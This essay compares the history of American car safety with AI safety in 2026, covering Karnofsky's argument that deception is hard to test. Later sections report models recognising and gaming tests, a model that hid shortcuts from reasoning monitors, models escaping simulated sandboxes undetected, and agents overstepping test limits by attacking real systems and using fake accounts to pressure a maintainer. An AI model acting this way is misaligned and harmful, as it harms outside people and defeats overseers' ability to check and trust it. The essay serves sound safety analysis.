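| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

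The US traffic fatality rate fell by 80% between 1966 and 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) lists the 2025 rate as the second lowest on record, after 2014. The rate rose sharply during the pandemic and has only now returned to its earlier level. Deaths fell by another 4.3% in the first quarter of 2026.

This doesn't prove that the 1966 Act worked. Stack puts the rate at 15.6 in the 1930s, so it had already fallen by almost two-thirds before any federal standards existed. Roads, drivers and hospitals were changing as well as cars.

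Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, tried to isolate how many lives changes to the cars themselves had saved. Since 1975, NHTSA had evaluated safety features one by one, usually by comparing vehicles built just before and just after a feature was introduced. Kahane applied these estimates to the official record of deaths. For example, if the new steering columns prevent 12.1% of driver deaths in frontal crashes, and 879 drivers died in such crashes in cars with the columns, then 1,000 would have died without them, so the columns saved 121 lives. Kahane repeated this calculation for every important feature and each year, allowing for overlaps between features, and estimated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

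The risk of death per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over that period. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles reduced the risk by 56% and everything else reduced it by 57%. The two effects multiply, so the remaining risk is 44% of 43%, or about 19% of its 1960 level.

Seat belts saved over 330,000 of the more than 600,000 lives that vehicle safety technology has saved since 1960, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. So more than half of the benefit depended on people fastening their belts. Kahane found only one abrupt improvement in the whole period, between 1984 and 1988, when state laws led millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

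### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the federal standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers who feel better protected will accept more risk, for example by driving faster to save time. He projected death rates from the trends before 1966 and found that the actual rates afterwards were no lower than projected. According to his analysis, fewer occupants died in each crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrian deaths.

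Kahane's estimate of lives saved can't refute this on its own, because it is an estimate of how many more people would have died if the same crashes had happened in older cars. If seat belts caused people to drive recklessly, the model would count survivors of the extra crashes as lives saved.

Kahane's other figures are more useful for testing whether worse driving cancelled out the benefits of safer cars. Peltzman had data only from the first years of the standards, when many older cars were still on the road. Even by 1975, safety technology had reduced the risk in the average vehicle by less than 10%, an effect that the large number of young baby-boom drivers could easily have hidden. Between 1983 and 2012, the vehicle risk fell by half. For worse driving to cancel that out, the risk from everything else would have had to double, but it fell by about a sixth. Better roads, better medicine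 and less drunk driving could have hidden some increase in reckless driving, but hardly enough to double the risk.

In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav also tested the idea directly, by comparing seat belt use and deaths across the American states. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. But the benefit they found was clearly smaller than the one NHTSA was using, so the figure of 613,501 may be too high. Peltzman's argument is weakest for features drivers don't notice, such as door latches, because these are unlikely to make them speed up.

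### Why carmakers changed

Gangloff gives much of the credit to research, and door latches are the best example. Manufacturers changed them within a few years of Cornell's first results on cars, though no law required it. But the change was cheap, and customers didn't have to do anything differently. The evidence for seat belts was just as good, yet almost nobody was using them in 1960.

Lee Vinsel's *Moving Violations* argues, according to a summary by Legal History Blog (2020), that regulation encouraged innovation by bringing communities of experts together. The dispute over the test dummy fits that argument well. To survive in court, a standard needed a dummy that behaved the same way every time and an agreed limit for each kind of injury, so the law created demand for injury biomechanics. NHTSA later adopted a dummy that General Motors had developed.

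Mashaw and Harfst are less impressed by the regulators. In their account, NHTSA responded to its defeats by largely giving up on new standards and instead recalling defective cars. Recalls were popular with judges and the public, but vehicle failures cause only about 2.4% of crashes, so recalls can't do much for safety. When the agency resumed making rules around 2000, it mostly required features that companies were already fitting. Coglianese, another legal scholar, has questioned whether the retreat was as great as they say. NHTSA's review found that the cost and weight its standards added to cars changed little between 1974 and 1986, which supports Mashaw and Harfst's account of those years.

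If most of the fall in vehicle risk came after 1983, new federal rules can't explain all of the later progress. Part of that progress was the delayed effect of older rules, as people began to wear the belts that carmakers had been fitting since the 1960s. Insurers also had a financial interest in fewer injuries. Liberty Mutual sponsored a Cornell crash study in 1953, and State Farm went to the Supreme Court over a car safety rule in 1983. The effect of lawsuits is harder to measure, since companies seldom say they changed a design because they feared lawsuits.

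Demand from buyers came last. Mashaw and Harfst write that "something resembling a market" for car safety has emerged since the 1990s, though they admit that little is known about its origins. Such a market could hardly have existed in 1956, when customers had no way to compare how cars would perform in a crash. Ratings made that comparison possible, and they depended on the dummies and injury limits that researchers and regulators had already produced. The market also has an obvious gap in protecting pedestrians. About 99% of the lives saved in Kahane's estimate were those of people inside cars and light trucks, although Haddon had complained in 1967 that designers were ignoring the pedestrians their cars hit.

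Research came first and probably mattered most, because standards, ratings and lawsuits all relied on its measurements. The law then required the resulting safety features in every car, including those whose buyers would not have paid for them. A feature that carmakers adopt voluntarily may reach only some customers for decades, as airbags did.

Carmakers now treat crash protection as part of designing a car. In the mid-1990s, Stack described how General Motors engineers surrounded passengers with a rigid cage and built the front and rear of the car to crumple and absorb energy. But conflicts over safety have continued. According to T2M's *Maintaining Safety Through Regulatory Enforcement*, some carmakers knew for more than a decade that airbags from the supplier Takata could be defective. The recall eventually covered over 60 million cars. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Energy and Commerce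 Committee, *Looking Under the Hood*, the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, complained that the industry was suing to challenge a rule requiring new cars to brake automatically when a collision is imminent.

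## Where the comparison with car safety holds and where it fails

AI companies have adopted safety research in much the same order as carmakers did, starting with methods that were cheap or that customers wanted. The comparison is weaker for testing. A crash test is good evidence of how a car will perform on the road, but AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a very capable system might fail too badly for anyone to learn from the failure.

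### Bridges, jet engines and seat belts

Stuart Russell has pointed out that civil engineers have no special term for building bridges that don't fall down and just call it building bridges. He concludes that making AI do what people want should be an ordinary part of AI research, so in his view a separate safety field is a sign of an immature discipline.

Mykel Kochenderfer is a Stanford engineer whose early work led to a system that prevents aircraft collisions. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), he says nobody would want the first bridge they ever built to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers start with something basic and improve it step by step, which is how aviation got from the Wright brothers' biplane to safe airliners.

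Yann LeCun made a similar argument about jet engines in May 2024, after Jan Leike left OpenAI saying that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun compared this to someone in 1925 demanding a way to control fast passenger jets, before the jet engine was invented. Flying became safe through decades of careful refinement, without any special method for safety, and LeCun expects the same of AI.

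Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts there is time for this. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he points out that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger kilometre by a factor of about 100, while AI might go "from bicycles (GPT-2) to spaceships (AGI) in a decade". LeCun's method could therefore be right but too slow. Aviation also has an obvious measure of success, landing safely, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

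Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses cars to make the opposite point from LeCun. People invented the car, crashed it many times, and then invented the seat belt and the airbag. Tegmark thinks learning from mistakes worked with cars because people could survive each mistake, but that it is a bad strategy for nuclear weapons or for AI more capable than people.

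Lexing Xie of the Australian National University drew up the fullest comparison in 2019, with parallel timelines for the car's engines, other components and laws. Xie compares algorithms to engines and argues that students of AI should learn more than the currently popular method, because steam, petrol, diesel and electric engines existed side by side for decades. Xie also traces British speed limits, which Parliament abolished in 1930 and partly restored in 1934, when road deaths reached a record 7,343 a year. Xie hopes that AI regulators won't wait for a record number of accidents before they act.

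Xie also describes where the analogy fails. A car has a designer, a driver and passengers, but it isn't clear whether someone using a voice assistant is more like a driver or a passenger. The question has become harder to answer now that people give an AI agent a task and come back hours later. The answer affects who should pay when something goes wrong. American courts began to settle the carmaker's share of the responsibility in 1968, but they are only starting to hear such cases about AI agents.

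### The five signs in each industry

| Sign of absorption | American cars | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers appear in general conferences | The automotive engineers' society took up crash research in 1955 | 8.3% of papers at the main conferences, up from 0.3% in 2019 |
| Ordinary developers use safety methods | Stronger door latches on 1956 models, safer steering columns from 1966 | Human feedback training, routine since ChatGPT |
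| Products must pass safety tests | Federal standards from January 1968 | Companies choose their own tests; California makes the largest follow their published frameworks |
| Safety staff can change or stop a release | Little public evidence about staff, but from 1968 every new car had to meet the standards | Tests delayed GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's leaders decided when to release it |
| Outside bodies check the results | Government crash ratings from 1979, insurers' tests from 1995 | Most testers need the company's consent; the European Commission has had power to test models since August |

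AI in 2026 most resembles the American car industry between 1956 and 1966, when manufacturers had adopted some of the outsiders' research and the law required very little of it. Regulation has come faster for AI, though. The first federal car standards came twelve years after the new door latches, while European AI rules that regulators can enforce came less than four years after ChatGPT.

Car safety and AI safety differ most in outside checking. Independent testers can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it, but they can't buy an unreleased AI model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic skipped testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

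Even when an AI company invites reviewers in, it can set the terms, and these can include a veto, which a car company does not have over its star rating. METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked from the company's report alone and that Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced fuller access for independent evaluators.

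### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. His December 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, explains why it may not be.

Karnofsky gives a deliberately simplified account of car testing. A company crashes some test cars, which gives it a pretty good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers then try the car where there is little traffic, and a steering fault will probably show up there. If a fault gets through anyway, it usually causes a handful of accidents, after which the company recalls the car, changes the design and tests it again. This works because the tests predict real crashes and the failures are small enough to learn from. He thinks most AI research is like this too. A company can check how well a program turns speech into text before putting it in a phone,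 and it can test a chatbot for toxic language in the same way.

Tests for deception or dangerous aims may be different, and he gives four reasons.

**The Lance Armstrong problem.** If researchers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving them less often, the model may have become more honest. It may also have become better at hiding its deception, or better at judging when it would be caught, so that it deceives them only when it wouldn't be. The test result is the same in all three cases. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career.

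The King Lear problem is named after the king who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and finds out what they really think of him once he has no power left. While people are testing an AI system, they can modify it or switch it off, so a system with almost any aim of its own has a reason to behave well. That reason could disappear if many copies of the system were running large parts of the economy and had a chance to take control, a situation nobody can safely stage as a test.

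Karnofsky uses Volkswagen's cars as an example of machines that behaved differently under test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this because they could test the cars on real roads and understand how the software worked. Both are harder with AI, because the equivalent of a road test would be to give an AI system a real opportunity to overpower people, and researchers understand much less of what happens inside a model. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the cheating software on purpose, so somebody knew about it, whereas training could produce a model that behaves well only in tests without anyone intending it.

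**The lab mice problem.** In 2022 AI systems were not capable enough to deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the ways that worried Karnofsky. Researchers were like doctors who could study human diseases only in mice. He thought this would change, but feared that by then companies would be using human-like systems for everything, leaving little time to act on the findings.

Nobody has experience of systems far more capable than people. Such systems might coordinate so well that having one supervise another would be useless, or they might alter their own workings to mislead anyone looking inside them. Karnofsky compares preparing for this to preparing to meet extraterrestrials. He distrusts anyone who is very confident that these problems will arise or that they won't.

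He ends with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another researcher worried about AI. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without references and using only tests a child can invent. Candidates who want to help and candidates who want to steal the money would both do their best to pass.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and they give it a test that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would fail nine times out of ten, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes it nine times out of ten, a pass reduces the chance only to about 9%, so they learn almost nothing from it. In both cases, a failure would show that the model has dangerous aims.

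### What happens when models recognise a test

The lab mice problem has largely passed, as Karnofsky expected, and researchers now have plenty of misbehaving models to study. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of their abilities. In one hacking test, which staff had made impossible to solve by setting it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as one of its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

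The Lance Armstrong problem has become more serious. UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American ones within months.

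The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of cases, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then ignore it, as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found cases in which awareness of a test had affected a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

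Experiments on other models suggest that believing it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In the clearest case of better behaviour, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a few days' work, and the post calls its findings very tentative.

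Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring improved its behaviour substantially, while giving it a false purpose made its behaviour worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks the test is about finishing a difficult job may treat a warning as another obstacle to get past.

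A model may also behave worse in a test because it treats nothing there as real. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code.

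*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. So its reasoning about simulation may have been more of an excuse for the attacks than a cause. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it thinks the situation is fake.

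A tester therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour will always be somewhat worse than the score, because the error can go in either direction, depending on what the model infers about the test. Crash tests also miss some problems, and cars that met every federal standard have done badly in the insurers' tests. But engineers can fix those gaps by adding another kind of crash test.

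Training can also hide a problem it was meant to remove. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is close to the situation Karnofsky imagined, in which misbehaviour appears to fall partly because the model shows less of it. The result doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, since penalising a model for writing about shortcuts will teach it not to write about them, whether or not it has aims of its own. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

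These findings make improved test results hard to interpret. In December, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat. On peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, but it also misreported some of the numbers in its solutions, so its cheating at first looked like a grader error. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

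Testers have sometimes declined to draw a conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on in January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so frequently on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Gradual release and incident reports

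One answer to imperfect tests is to release a system slowly. Kochenderfer's example is Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis. After extensive simulation, it drove many miles in a few places such as San Francisco, used what it learned to improve the simulations, and then expanded. Stanford HAI quotes him as saying there is "no hard guarantee" that a simulation has not missed something. Rare failures are especially easy to miss, because a system that fails badly once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 simulated tasks without such a failure.

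Gradual release helps with the Lance Armstrong problem, because if a model behaves well only in tests, its bad behaviour should show up in ordinary use if somebody is checking. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between tests and real use only because OpenAI had records of both. Gradual release helps much less with the King Lear problem, because an AI system gains power over people as it runs more of the economy, while a taxi gains none when its operator expands to more cities. Gradual release also doesn't prevent accidents before release, such as those in 2026, when agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests.

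Those accidents show that people can learn from some AI failures. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the Mythos 5 attack caused no real-world harm. The institute published a report within weeks and paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing. This is much like a recall followed by a new design, and it is evidence against any claim that AI failures are always too large to learn from. Karnofsky's argument still holds because it is about future systems that could take control. But the chance to learn from small failures first is more valuable than his essay suggests, provided they resemble the large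 ones.

Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the incident. A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a police record, and Cornell's researchers based their research on thousands of these records. But two of the organisations that Claude models broke into in 2026 did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

### Looking inside models and watching what they do

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, researchers can look inside the model. Karnofsky thought a system would find it considerably harder to disguise its internal workings than to act deceptively. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to those workings because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers can also suppress the internal signs that a model has recognised a test, then see how it behaves. When Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model, the model behaved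 somewhat worse, which an ordinary test couldn't have shown. The experiment can still miss any awareness that wasn't suppressed.

Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, is more doubtful about interpretability. He suspects that the concepts inside AI systems are messy, so any description simple enough for people to understand will fall short of the 99.999% reliability that safety needs. He thinks interpretability is more useful for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception. For truly dangerous uses he puts more trust in detection, and quotes a former colleague who said that burglars stay away because of the alarm and not the lock. An attacker has to avoid detection every time but needs to get past a model's refusals only once.

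That argument is about people who misuse AI. It is less reassuring when the model is what people need to detect, and the December findings suggest that detection is getting weaker. UK AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, with the model's safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

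Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a different problem, since models can do more without putting their reasoning into words. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had anticipated. A crash dummy made in 1970 did not become less accurate as cars improved, but AI testers may have to rebuild their tools repeatedly to keep up with the models.

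### Warnings before disasters

AI has one clear advantage over cars because people worried about it early. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* notes that the first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and that many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. People made both technologies safer by studying what went wrong, which meant that some people died before the improvements came. People were already testing AI for a wide range of harms when the products were still chatbots and image generators. Wiener's warning came more than sixty years before ChatGPT, while De Haven began his research after cars had been killing people for decades.

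An early warning is most useful if people also know what to do about it. In Xie's timeline, at least one car safety rule came before the crashes. In 1865, four years before the first fatal car accident, the British Parliament limited road vehicles to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk in front of those pulling several wagons. But Xie attributes the law to lobbying by the railway and horse-drawn transport businesses, and it removed most of the car's advantage over a horse. The measures that later saved the most lives, such as seat belts and stronger doors, came from detailed records of how people were injured.

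AI researchers have no equivalent of car crash records for the disasters they most want to prevent, and they hope never to have one. They have to judge from smaller failures and theory which precautions are useful, like seat belts, and which are needless burdens, like the early rule that someone walk ahead of a car carrying a red flag.
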